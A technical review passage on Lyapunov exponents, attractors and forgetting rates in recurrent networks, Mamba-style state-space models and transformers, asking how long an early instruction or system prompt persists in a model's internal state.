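Vogt and colleagues tested whether a network's spectrum can be used to predict how well it performs. They trained 1,200 networks to reproduce a signal, 1,200 LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, and 1,600 networks of eight types to classify handwritten digits read one row at a time. For each task, they divided the networks into a more accurate and a less accurate group, then tried to predict each network's group from its exponents. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the more accurate networks that were selected with the share of selected networks that were in the more accurate group. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5 when half the networks are in the more accurate group.

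| Task | Largest exponent | Mean exponent | Features learned from the whole spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reconstruction | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Character prediction | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Digit classification | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.859 |

The largest exponent, which sets the memory time in the simple formula, predicted performance well on one task but barely predicted it on the other two. The learned features did better on all three, but they came from a network trained on the accuracy of other networks on the same task. So the spectrum contains information about performance, but how to extract it has to be learned for each task.

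Spectra computed before any training on the digit task predicted final accuracy with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.35 for the training loss after a tenth of the training. Part of this success may come from recognising the type of network, since none of the plain recurrent networks reached the accurate group. The tasks are also short (100 characters or 28 rows of pixels), and accuracy on them is only indirect evidence of how long a network retains a particular input.

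### Holding a value on a line

One way for a network to hold information for a long time is to have a direction along which its state does not drift. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) define a continuous attractor as a connected set of states where every state in the set stays where it is and nearby states move towards the set. If the set is a line, it is called a line attractor, and the position along it can store a number. In their two-unit example, the exponent is 0 along the line and −2 across it, so noise that pushes the state off the line decays while the stored number remains. The title of the 2023 paper *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* suggests that there are alternatives, but the paper grants that continuous attractors avoid both vanishing and exploding gradients in the long run.

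Almost any change to the weights destroys a perfect line. In the two-unit example, a small change leaves either one stable point or two stable points with an unstable one between them. A track remains where the line was, and the state still moves quickly onto it, then drifts slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues prove that the drift after time *t*, averaged over starting positions, is at most *t* times the highest speed on the track.

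They also trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks to remember an angle, which calls for a ring instead of a line. Every solution contained a slow ring, and most rings had alternating stable and unstable points around them. The networks usually performed well over the 256 steps they were trained on. Over longer times, the remembered angle drifted to the nearest stable point. A ring with eight evenly spaced stable points, for example, would eventually be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees, but it would remember indefinitely which of eight sectors the angle started in. Two networks with the same error at step 256 can have very different errors later, depending on how many stable points they have.

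*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) analysed a ring in another trained network and found one stable and one unstable point. Given enough time, almost every angle on that ring would drift to the same place, and the original angle would be lost. By contrast, *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) studied networks in which units scale down one another's activity, and found that the highest speed on their rings was only about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. By the bound above, the average drift at a speed of 10⁻³ is at most 0.1 after 100 units of time.

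These structures seem to form suddenly during training. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained networks to add two numbers shown at different times. Accuracy barely improved at first. In one network, a new arrangement of slow states appeared around the 120th pass through the training data, and accuracy then rose abruptly. Simplified versions of the network solved the task with approximate line attractors that covered the range of possible sums.

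The task also affects which mechanism a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), some networks kept a memory in a slowly changing state and others in a repeating sequence of states. Adding time to the task after the network's response could change which mechanism emerged.

### Holding a choice between attractors

Separate attractors hold information without any slow direction. The simplest example is a one-number network with no input:

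x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

It has stable points at about 0.96 and −0.96, and an unstable point at 0. The derivative at either stable point is 2 × (1 − 0.96²), or about 0.17 if the stable point isn't rounded to 0.96 first, so the exponent is about −1.8 per step. The half-life is 0.4 steps, and 1% of a difference remains after 2.6 steps by the horizon formula.

Whether the formula is right depends on which two runs we compare:

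| Step | Difference between starts at 0.5 and 0.4 | Difference between starts at 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 1.91 |

The first pair starts on the same side of zero, and the difference soon disappears. The second pair starts on opposite sides, and the difference grows to 1.91 and stays there. Both pairs end at points with an exponent of −1.8. If the sign of x stands for "answer in French" or "answer in English", the instruction persists indefinitely even though the exponent is strongly negative.

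The same contraction that erases small differences also erases small disturbances, which protects the choice. Suppose an input *u* is added inside the tanh at each step. Starting from 0.96, a single input has to be below about −1.9 to flip the sign. A steady input of −0.5 never flips it, however long it lasts. A steady input of −0.6 flips it at the twelfth step, so the network follows its instruction for eleven steps and then loses it. The sign then stays negative even if the input stops.

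When a memory is stored as a choice between attractors, an exponent rising towards zero can mean that the memory is about to fail, whereas on a line attractor an exponent near zero means that the stored value lasts. In the one-number network, a steady input of −0.5 moves the upper stable point to about 0.80 and raises the exponent there from −1.8 to −0.34. At an input of about −0.53, the exponent reaches zero and the stable point disappears.

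A negative exponent can mean either that the network has forgotten an instruction or that it holds the instruction firmly. To find out which, we can check whether the two runs' states converge when both receive the same continuation. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) counts the stable responses that a network can have to one input sequence. If the count is one, the starting state eventually stops mattering. In one of the paper's tasks, the right response depends on context, and a network has to learn two stable responses to solve it. A network also needs more than one stable response to keep following an instruction throughout a long text.

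Trained networks use separate attractors. Engelken and colleagues note that they often have several stable states. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes networks that receive two cues, separated by a delay, and report whether they match. The first cue sends the state to one of two stable points, where it stays during the delay. The second cue then moves it to one of four, one for each combination of cues, so the effect of the second cue depends on the first. Attractors of this kind can also repair a damaged memory. Cohen and Lengyel (2025) explain in *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks* that a network started from a noisy or incomplete version of a stored pattern moves to the complete one.

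### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

With thousands of units, nobody can solve for the stable points by hand. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced a numerical method, which Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied to text. For a state h with N numbers, define

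q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

The quantity q is the squared distance that the state moves in one step without input, divided by N. The method starts from many states that the network visits during its task and adjusts each one to make q as small as possible. A state with q = 0 is a fixed point, and one with a very small q is a slow point. The Jacobian at each point then shows which directions shrink, grow or persist nearby. An eigenvalue λ of that Jacobian has a time constant of |1/ln|λ||, the number of tokens after which about 37% of a difference remains.

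Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the network's state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position along this line attractor was in effect a running tally of good and bad words. The other network types and two further sets of reviews gave similar results. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the extension to more classes, where the line becomes a triangle for three classes and a shape of N − 1 dimensions for N classes.

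The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the rest less. Yelp reviews averaged about 175 words, so around 84% of the first word's effect along the slowest direction would remain at the end of an average review. These figures describe a network that receives no input. Linearizing around the average word gave the same results, but the average word was almost identical to a zero input, so this is little evidence of how real text changes the rates. The linear model also had an error of about 10% after one step, and its errors accumulated over a document.

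### A word that changes how later words are read

Counting good and bad words can't explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the mechanism that does, using a gated network trained on the same kind of reviews. The word "not" is the closest thing to an instruction in this older work, because it changes what the network does with the words that follow while contributing little sentiment of its own.

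They needed a second Jacobian, the input Jacobian, which measures how much the state changes in response to a small change in the incoming word. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they compared the input Jacobian after that word with the one on the line attractor. Most words barely changed it, but words such as "not", "never" and "very" changed it a lot. These modifiers push the state off the line, into a region where the network responds differently to its input. After "not", a positive word raises the prediction less, or even lowers it, and a negative word lowers it less, or even raises it.

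Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these sideways pushes. When the researchers removed the part of the state along those directions at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to modifiers but still added up good and bad words. This shows that the network uses the trace, which a successful probe would not show.

The state returned to the line within about five to ten tokens of a modifier. The average time constants in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens (half-lives of about 1.8 and 3.0). Even in the slower direction, only 1% of a push would remain after 20 tokens. In the same kind of network, a push along another direction lasts about 1,000 tokens, but that direction stores the running total. The largest exponent describes that direction, so using it to estimate how long "not" stays in force would give an answer more than 200 times too long.

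The effect of "not" fades quickly, which suits the language, where a negation usually covers only a few words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained networks on an invented language in which "not" reversed the next four words and "extremely" strengthened only the next one. The sideways push from "not" lasted four steps, and the push from "extremely" lasted one. The networks had learned how long each modifier should apply, and their decay rates reflected the rules of the training task more than any fixed limit on their memory.

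## How quickly do state-space language models forget what they were told?

A state-space language model such as Mamba computes its own forgetting rate at every token, so nobody has to estimate it from the outside. A Mamba layer works on many channels in parallel. Each channel keeps a few numbers (16 in the first version of Mamba), called modes, which don't read one another. One mode follows the rule

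h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) u(t), with a(t) = e^(−rΔ(t))

Here u(t) is the channel's input at token *t*, B(t) sets how strongly that input enters the mode, and r is a positive number that training fixes. The timescale Δ(t) is also positive, and the model computes it from the current token. A large Δ(t) erases much of the old content and writes the new token strongly. When Δ(t) is close to zero, the mode barely changes. Because B and Δ depend on the token, researchers call these models selective.

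Write w(t) for Δ(t) B(t) u(t), which is what token *t* adds to the mode. If the mode starts empty, its content after three tokens is

h(3) = w(3) + a(3) w(2) + a(3) a(2) w(1)

The first token's contribution has passed through two decay factors, the second's through one, and the third's through none. In general, the direct contribution of token *s* to the state at token *t* is

w(s) × a(s+1) × … × a(t) = w(s) × e^(−r[Δ(s+1) + … + Δ(t)])

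Each later token therefore has its own decay rate, rΔ, and the rates add up.

Suppose a mode decays at a rate of 0.001 on 90% of tokens and 0.05 on the other 10%, perhaps punctuation or the start of a new topic. The mean rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059 per token, which gives a half-life of about 117 tokens. The fast tokens cause 85% of the decay. If the text had twice as many of them, the half-life would fall to about 64 tokens, and if it had none, the half-life would rise to 693. An instruction held in the same mode of the same model can therefore fade ten times faster in one conversation than in another.

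The decay product is also the mode's Jacobian product when the input is fixed. Because the update rule is linear in h, the product is exact for differences of any size, and because the modes don't mix, no difference within a single layer can grow before it decays. Linearity also removes an ambiguity found in older recurrent networks, where a negative exponent could mean either forgetting or a stable choice between attractors. A single state-space layer can't maintain such a choice. If the decay product goes to zero, two copies of the layer that read the same inputs converge to the same state wherever they started. A stack of these layers behaves the same way if the decay factors stay below 1 by a fixed margin, since convergence in each layer makes the next layer's inputs converge.

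### Influence falls exponentially with distance

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved a general version of this result for one layer. They measure a token's influence by the derivative of a later output with respect to that token's input, and show that

influence of token *s* at token *t* ≤ C e^(−κ(t−s)), with κ = ln(1/a_max)

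where C is a constant and a_max is the largest decay factor of any mode at any token. The proof requires bounded inputs, smooth functions and decay factors strictly between 0 and 1, conditions that Mamba and many related designs meet. It also covers an indirect effect, which is that a token's timescale changes how much of the older content survives.

The theorem establishes the shape of the decay but only loosely limits its speed, because a_max comes from the slowest mode at its slowest token. For the mode in the example, κ is 0.001, so the bound allows a half-life of 693 tokens, although the typical half-life is 117. If any mode in the layer had a rate of 0.00001 at even one token, the bound would allow a half-life of about 69,000 tokens.

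Wang and colleagues found that in Mamba models of several sizes, a token's influence on the last token fell roughly exponentially with the distance between them, both before training and throughout it. Since an untrained model has learned nothing about language, the decay comes at least partly from the architecture. They also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The most influential tokens were at the beginning and end of the text in Pythia, but clustered near the end in Mamba. Over the nearest 128 tokens, the ratio of Mamba's influence to Pythia's also fell roughly exponentially with distance.

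These derivatives measure the effect of small changes to a token's input and could miss the effect of replacing a whole instruction. A retrieval test gives a more direct comparison. The researchers hid a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in a long document and then asked about it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, found the statement about equally well wherever it was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did worse when the statement was near the beginning.

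They also fixed one mode's decay factor at 1, so that its content never fades, in small Mamba models trained to look up values in a list of 256 pairs. Accuracy in a two-layer model rose from 36% to 56%. This is good evidence that decay causes some of the forgetting, but the remaining errors suggest another cause too. A mode that never fades keeps everything the model writes to it, so the entries accumulate and overlap.

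### What Mamba's largest exponent does and doesn't settle

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, proved that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a layer in Mamba or its successor Mamba-2 is at most zero. They wanted to know whether small rounding errors from low-precision arithmetic would grow exponentially from token to token, and this bound rules that out. Calculating how long a layer retains information requires the exponent's actual value, because the bound allows both zero, which would mean no exponential forgetting, and −0.1, which would mean a half-life of about seven tokens.

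Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, point out that the proof fixes the timescale, B and the state readout matrix at their values from the original run. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, likewise describe the argument as treating the recurrence as a fixed system for each input. But if the input changes slightly, the model computes a different timescale, so the changed run forgets at a different rate from the original. Each step can then add to the difference between the runs, and the exponent doesn't include these additions.

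To bound the total, Humphries and Midgley write the update as a weighted average:

h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) c(t)

where c(t) is the value the mode would settle at if the current input continued forever. They then measure the change in the timescale as a ratio. If the two runs' timescales differ by at most a factor e^ρ, their decay factors differ by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a(t)). A step with a tiny timescale removes little of the old difference, but by this inequality it also adds little new difference, so the additions can't accumulate without limit. An earlier bound measured the change by subtraction and grew in proportion to the length of the text unless the timescale stayed above some minimum.

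For two runs of one mode, the new bound is

gap at token *t* ≤ P × (starting gap) + (1 − P) × [η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)]

P is the product of the decay factors so far, η is the largest difference between the two runs' values of c, and M is a limit on the size of c and of the starting state in the second run. If the timescales differ by at most 10% and the values of c are identical, the bracket is 0.2M, a tenth of the distance from −M to M, however long the text is. For small changes, any bound that uses only these three quantities must be at least about half as large. Mamba's released code uses a slightly different input term, so the bound for it also needs an upper limit on the timescale.

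How much the objection matters for an instruction depends on the layer. When two prompts precede the same text, the first layer receives identical inputs in both runs after the first few tokens of that text. From then on the bracket is zero, so only the decay product remains and holding the timescale at its nominal value is correct. A higher layer receives the output of the layers below, which still differs between the runs, so its timescales differ. Once the two runs generate different text, the timescales differ in every layer.

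The bound limits how far apart two runs can get but doesn't set a minimum speed at which a prompt must fade. It is also very loose for whole blocks of a network. On two small models trained on one day of stock-exchange orders, the block-level bounds were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times larger than the biggest effect a gradient search found. Zubić and Scaramuzza prove exponential forgetting only for models that lose stored energy, in a mathematical sense, at a minimum rate whatever the input. They don't claim that every trained Mamba meets their strongest conditions.

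### Fast and slow memories in one model

An average rate can be badly wrong if some of a model's memories fade within a sentence and others last for pages. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, found both in a 130-million-parameter model with a single recurrent layer and 15 memory heads. Each head has a decay factor that depends on the input, as Mamba's modes do, though the model isn't a Mamba model. Six heads had "half-lives" of 1 to 3 tokens and nine had half-lives of 5 to 322, although all 15 had the same design. Wang uses "half-life" to mean the time until 1/e, or about 37%, of a memory remains. At a steady decay rate, a memory with a 322-token "half-life" would fall to one half after about 223 tokens.

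Suppose an instruction leaves half its trace in a head with a half-life of 2 tokens and half in one with a half-life of 223. After 100 tokens, about 37% of the trace remains, almost all of it in the slow head. Averaging the two decay rates first would give a half-life of about 4 tokens and predict that less than a ten-millionth remains. The slow heads determine the persistence horizon if the model uses what they hold, but the study didn't test whether it does. The study's retention figures also exclude losses from overwriting, in which each write partly replaces what the memory held under similar keys.

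In the same model, a constant component of the state can make memory look longer than it is. Besides the memory heads, the model has a state vector that it rewrites at every token. Two of these vectors 1,500 tokens apart had a cosine similarity of about 0.65, but nearly all of it came from a direction that is present whatever the text. After subtracting each sequence's average, the similarity was 0.31 at a distance of one token and about zero at 256. Comparing two runs with different prompts avoids this problem because anything common to both cancels.

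In *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models*, Gopal, Pirbadian and colleagues (2026) define effective memory length as the number of tokens after which the decay product falls below 0.001. They report that in their company's 1.2-billion-parameter state-space model, roughly the last 256 tokens of a 512-token passage dominate the state. If the decay product reaches 0.001 at 256 tokens, its half-life is about 26 tokens.

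Some of the paper's evidence on longer passages is hard to interpret. In its experiments, the model answers questions from a saved state instead of rereading the passage, and the paper proves that the two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic. But for passages of 2,400 tokens or more, loading the state scored 15 points lower than rereading. The paper attributes this gap to forgetting, but the same model would forget just as much while rereading.

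Instructions usually come at the start of the context, where Mamba can recall information better than exponential decay suggests. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list and lowest for those in the middle. They also used a smaller Mamba model, with 1.4 billion parameters, to check the findings.

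To find the cause, the researchers looked for slow channels, meaning those in which at least 70% of the modes kept at least 70% of their content from the start of the list to its end. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. The researchers then set the slow channels' decay factors to zero in the three layers that had the most of them, while the model read the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, but doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The model therefore uses its slow channels to recall early text.

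A mode that keeps 70% of its content over 500 tokens has a half-life of about 970 tokens. After 2,000 tokens at that rate, 24% of an instruction's trace would remain, compared with less than 0.001% in the mode with a half-life of 117 tokens. Good recall of the beginning of a short list may not carry over to a long document, since Mamba-Codestral did worst on statements near the beginning. In Falcon-Mamba, inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall at every position, most for the latest statements. When every statement used the same verb, the model recalled the middle of the list worse than when the verbs varied. The researchers attribute this to larger timescales and so faster forgetting.

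What an instruction says may also affect how much of it survives. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to rebuild a text from the final state of an unmodified Mamba model. For a model with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. On 256-token passages of news, the reconstructions left out 50.8% of the numbers with this model and 22.7% with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Reconstructions were also worse for the names of organisations, mathematics and African American Vernacular English. The kinds of word the model lost most often tended to be rarer in its training data.

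On this evidence, a model given a rule such as "refuse refunds above 500 dollars" might forget the dollar figure before the rule's general meaning. But a reconstruction could also fail because of the decoder. Rebuilding a passage word for word is also a much harder test than keeping one rule, so these scores can't be converted into a persistence horizon.

A trace must also reach the output to have an effect. Since the modes of a layer don't interact, the layer's output is an exact sum with one term per mode. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) used this sum to measure how much each mode contributes. In models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, the modes that mattered most changed with the text. When only half the modes were kept, using the same ones throughout produced about twice the error of choosing them separately for each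 1,024-token window, at least in the most affected layers. Holding B at its average removed most of this effect, while holding the timescale at its average changed almost nothing.

The timescale determines how fast each mode decays, but B largely determines which modes the model uses. B depends on the instruction's words as the model stores them, so two instructions of equal length could end up in modes with very different half-lives. Bhattacharya measured which modes the model uses, not how long they retain information, so those results alone don't give a memory time.

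### From one layer to the whole stack

Within a layer, a fading mode can't pass its content to a slower one. A higher layer can. It reads the output of the layer below at every token, and it can write what it finds there into modes of its own. Consider two layers with one mode each, both with a decay factor of 0.99, where the second reads the first. A token's trace in the first layer falls to 1% after about 460 tokens. In the second layer, its effect after *n* tokens is proportional to

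(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ

The trace grows for about 100 tokens, to 37 times its starting size, because the first layer keeps passing it to the layers above. It takes about 760 tokens to fall to 1% of its peak.

The long-run exponent is still ln 0.99, or about −0.01, in both layers. While the model reads a given text, information only moves up through the layers, so the Jacobian of all the states, ordered from the bottom layer to the top, is triangular with the decay factors on its diagonal. Under the conditions of Oseledets' theorem, the exponents of the stack are the average logarithms of those factors. Depth only adds entries off the diagonal, so the Lyapunov spectrum does not reflect the extra 300 tokens or any other transient growth.

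Gopal and colleagues provide some evidence of this upward flow. They saved the states of all 24 layers after their model had read a paragraph, loaded them into a fresh run and asked a question. The answers scored 73.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The score was 72.5 when they loaded only the bottom 12 layers' states, 65.0 with only the top 12, and 35.0 with none. When the lower states were loaded, the upper layers could apparently recover almost everything they needed while the model read the question.

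If each layer extends the reach of the one below, deeper models should make better use of long texts. Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, moderate differences in depth had little effect. With 8,192 tokens, deeper models predicted text better up to a point, but those with 64 or 72 layers did worse. The researchers attribute this decline to each layer averaging over past tokens, which after many layers makes the hidden states of different tokens too similar to tell apart. However, average prediction error is only indirect evidence of how well a model retains an early instruction.

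### Hybrid models

Some language models combine state-space layers with attention layers, as Jamba does with Mamba and transformer layers. The exponential bound doesn't apply to such a model as a whole, because the bound's proof assumes that all of a layer's information about the past has passed through decay factors below 1. An attention layer can read an instruction's cached keys and values, which don't decay, and the state-space layers above it can write the retrieved information into their states again.

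One attention layer is enough to provide such a path, as long as the instruction's entries are still in its cache. Griffin, another hybrid, uses local attention, which covers only a window of recent tokens. Once an instruction has left that window, it can influence the output only through the recurrent layers or by being relayed from one window to the next. Even with full attention, escaping the bound guarantees only that the model can access the instruction. The slower forgetting in transformers depends on how much weight the instruction still gets.

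### Decay rates and system prompts

Wang and colleagues warn that an instruction at the end of the input can easily override a state-space model's system prompt. They base this on an experiment in which small three-layer models classified images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Replacing the last 32 pixels with noise cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while replacing the first 32 cut it only to 66%. A transformer's accuracy fell more with noise at the beginning (from 58% to 45%) than with noise at the end (to 54%).

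Applying results from pixels to system prompts is a large extrapolation, because these models had no instructions to follow and were far smaller than a chat model. The paper also suggests that further training may not remove the weakness, because the exponential bound holds for any weights. But the weights set the decay rates, so training could in principle make a few modes decay slowly enough to last through any realistic conversation. Falcon-Mamba's slow channels suggest that this is possible.

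None of these studies measured decay rates after a system prompt and compared them with the moment when the model stopped following it. Measuring the rates would take little extra computation, because a state-space model already computes them as it reads a conversation. Adding them up across tokens would show what fraction of the prompt's direct trace survives in each mode after each token. Running the same conversation with a different system prompt would then show how much the other layers had added to that trace, and whether the remaining difference between the two runs' states still changed the reply.

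## Can a Lyapunov exponent be defined for a transformer?

The theory of Lyapunov exponents assumes a state of fixed size, so that one step's Jacobian can multiply the next. A transformer doesn't meet this assumption, because its cache holds the keys and values of *n* tokens before a step and of *n* + 1 tokens afterwards. The Jacobian from one cache to the next has more rows than columns, and the model never returns to an earlier state. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives this growth as one reason theorems from classical dynamics don't apply unchanged to text generation.

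Most published exponents for transformers use some other unit of time. A transformer can repeat a computation over layers, tokens and, in some models, loops, which are repeated passes through the same group of layers.

| Unit of time | What happens in one step | Is the map the same each time? | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One layer updates every token's hidden state | No, each layer has its own weights | About 6 to 100 |
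| Loops | The shared layers update the hidden states again | Yes | Adjustable |
| Tokens | The model reads or writes one more token | Same weights, but a larger state | Up to the context window |

Only a rate per token gives a persistence horizon.

### Stretching from layer to layer

The number of tokens doesn't change during one pass through the layers, so the state keeps its size. Each layer adds an update to it:

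x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) contains the hidden states of all the tokens after ℓ layers. The Jacobians are square and can be multiplied, but a model with L layers has only L of them, so there is no long-run limit. The exponent can only be defined over a finite time, as (1/L) ln σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the product of all L Jacobians.

Farid measured this exponent in two Pythia models, with 70 million parameters (6 layers) and 160 million (12 layers), at several points from before training began to when it ended. Farid averaged the results over eight prompts with a 16-token context. To find σ₁, Farid used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and then by its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the model stretches most.

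| Measurement | 70M, before training | 70M, after | 160M, before training | 160M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment between layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

A whole stack can have a higher exponent than its layers because the single-layer exponents leave out the growth of the hidden states. In the smaller model, a typical layer's greatest stretch rose from about 2-fold to 10-fold during training. The exponent of the whole stack changed much less, and in that model it settled within the first 3% of training.

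The two can differ because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose two layers each stretch one direction tenfold and leave the others alone. If both stretch the same direction, the greatest total stretch is 100-fold, but if the directions are perpendicular, it is 10-fold. The alignment score is the logarithm of the greatest total stretch, divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's greatest stretch, so it is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Training lowered the score in both models.

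An exponent of 1.1 over six layers means that the input change the model is most sensitive to grows about 700-fold by the last layer, partly because the hidden states themselves get larger. The exponent measures only this growth here, whereas a positive exponent in a system that runs indefinitely would suggest chaos. It doesn't measure how long an instruction persists, because a new token goes through the same layers whether the instruction came ten tokens earlier or ten thousand.

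### Which parts of a layer stretch a difference

*Chaos in reason* separates a layer into four parts and derives an exact Jacobian for each. The measurements come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. A second model with 3.8 billion parameters gave qualitatively the same results.

The feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, stretches differences between its inputs. Its largest stretch factor was above 1 in every layer, and a randomly chosen difference grew on average in all but the first few layers. The stretching was strongest near the end of the model.

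Attention transmits a difference both through the hidden states it averages and through the weights of the average, which the difference also alters. Apart from scaling by the layer's fixed matrices, averaging alone can't give a token a larger difference than the largest one among the tokens it attends to. The change in weights can, because a small change in the attention scores can shift weight between very different tokens. This effect would vanish if attention put all its weight on one token, but in the model tested, the entropy of the weights, a measure of their spread, stayed between about 40% and 80% of its maximum.

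Over the whole sequence, attention's greatest stretch was also above 1 in every layer, and it grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Part of that growth may come from counting the same difference at many tokens. If changing an early token produces a difference of the same size at each of *N* later tokens, the combined difference is √N times as long as the difference at any one of them, but the instruction's effect on the next word would be no larger.

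Normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, usually counteracts this growth. It removes any difference that lies along the hidden state itself and divides the rest by the state's root-mean-square size. For the hidden state (3, 4), that size is about 3.5. A difference of (0.3, 0.4) lies along the state and disappears, while the perpendicular difference (−0.4, 0.3) shrinks in length from 0.5 to 0.14. If the size were below 1, the perpendicular difference would grow.

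The fourth part is the residual connection, which adds each block's input back to its output. A difference that normalisation removes from a block's input therefore still reaches the next layer.

The researchers made a small change to one token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The resulting difference grew over the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers it was almost exactly proportional to the original change, as a Jacobian product predicts for small changes. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) also treats depth as time and computes full Jacobians of trained language models. As mentioned earlier, it found that the Jacobians are non-normal in early layers and nearly symmetric in late ones.

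Attention is the only one of the four parts that moves information between tokens. The others can enlarge or shrink an instruction's trace once it has reached the current token.

### Quasi-Lyapunov exponents and token sensitivity

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, proposed a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for layers. It compares a small change made at layer *m* with the difference it causes at layer *n*:

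(1/(n − m)) ln(size of the difference at layer *n* / size of the change at layer *m*)

Their experiment looked only one layer ahead. They gave the 40-layer Qwen2-14B the sentence "Cats are animals" and changed one number in one token's hidden state by 0.01 or 1%. They labelled each number in the next layer as divergent if it changed by more than the original change, and as convergent otherwise. Early layers mostly converged and deeper ones showed much more divergence, which they took as evidence of chaotic regions.

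These labels are a poor guide to whether the whole difference grows. A hidden state in this model has 5,120 numbers. If each number changed by half the length of the original difference, all would count as convergent, even though the whole difference would be 36 times longer. The labels can also show divergence when the difference stays constant relative to the hidden states, because the hidden states grow by about 8% per layer through most of the model.

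In another test, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the values in each layer's output to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But they changed every layer's output, so the test doesn't show how far a single small change would grow.

They also define an exponent over generated tokens, with the embedded text as the state, but report no measurement of it. The definition takes the limit of ever smaller changes, which is uninformative if the program always picks the most likely token. A small enough change to the prompt's embeddings then leaves every choice the same, so the difference stays at its starting size and the exponent is zero, even if a larger change would strongly affect the model's output.

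In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) built a transformer whose weights vary smoothly with depth, so that depth acts as continuous time. They considered the full Lyapunov spectrum infeasible to compute, since the state for a text of 1,000 tokens, at 768 numbers per token, contains 768,000 numbers. Instead, they estimated how a change to one earlier token affects one later token as depth increases. In a text about the band BIGBANG, this measure highlighted the band's name as an influence on the next word, "its".

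This is the depth-based measure closest to what a study of instructions needs. For a single pair of tokens, it gives the strength of one token's influence on the other but not a forgetting rate. Computing it between an instruction and progressively later tokens would show how the instruction's influence changes with distance. The equation that Tong and colleagues use measures only the direct effect of one token on another. To measure an instruction's whole influence, the equation would also have to include the paths through the tokens in between, which Xiang calls relay.

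### Exponents over loops

A long-run exponent makes sense for a looped model because the map repeats, the state keeps its size and the loop can run indefinitely. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at ICML in 2026, computed the spectra of two such models. Ouro-1.4B was mildly chaotic, while Huginn-0125 converged in every direction. Earlier studies had compared the hidden states of successive loops, a method that can't distinguish slow convergence from weak chaos.

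In both models, strong stretching in some parts nearly cancels strong shrinking in others. This cancellation is spread across 25 sublayers in Ouro, while in Huginn it occurs between the component that feeds the input back in and the first shared block. Measurements at eight points in Huginn's training showed that the convergence appeared early and remained.

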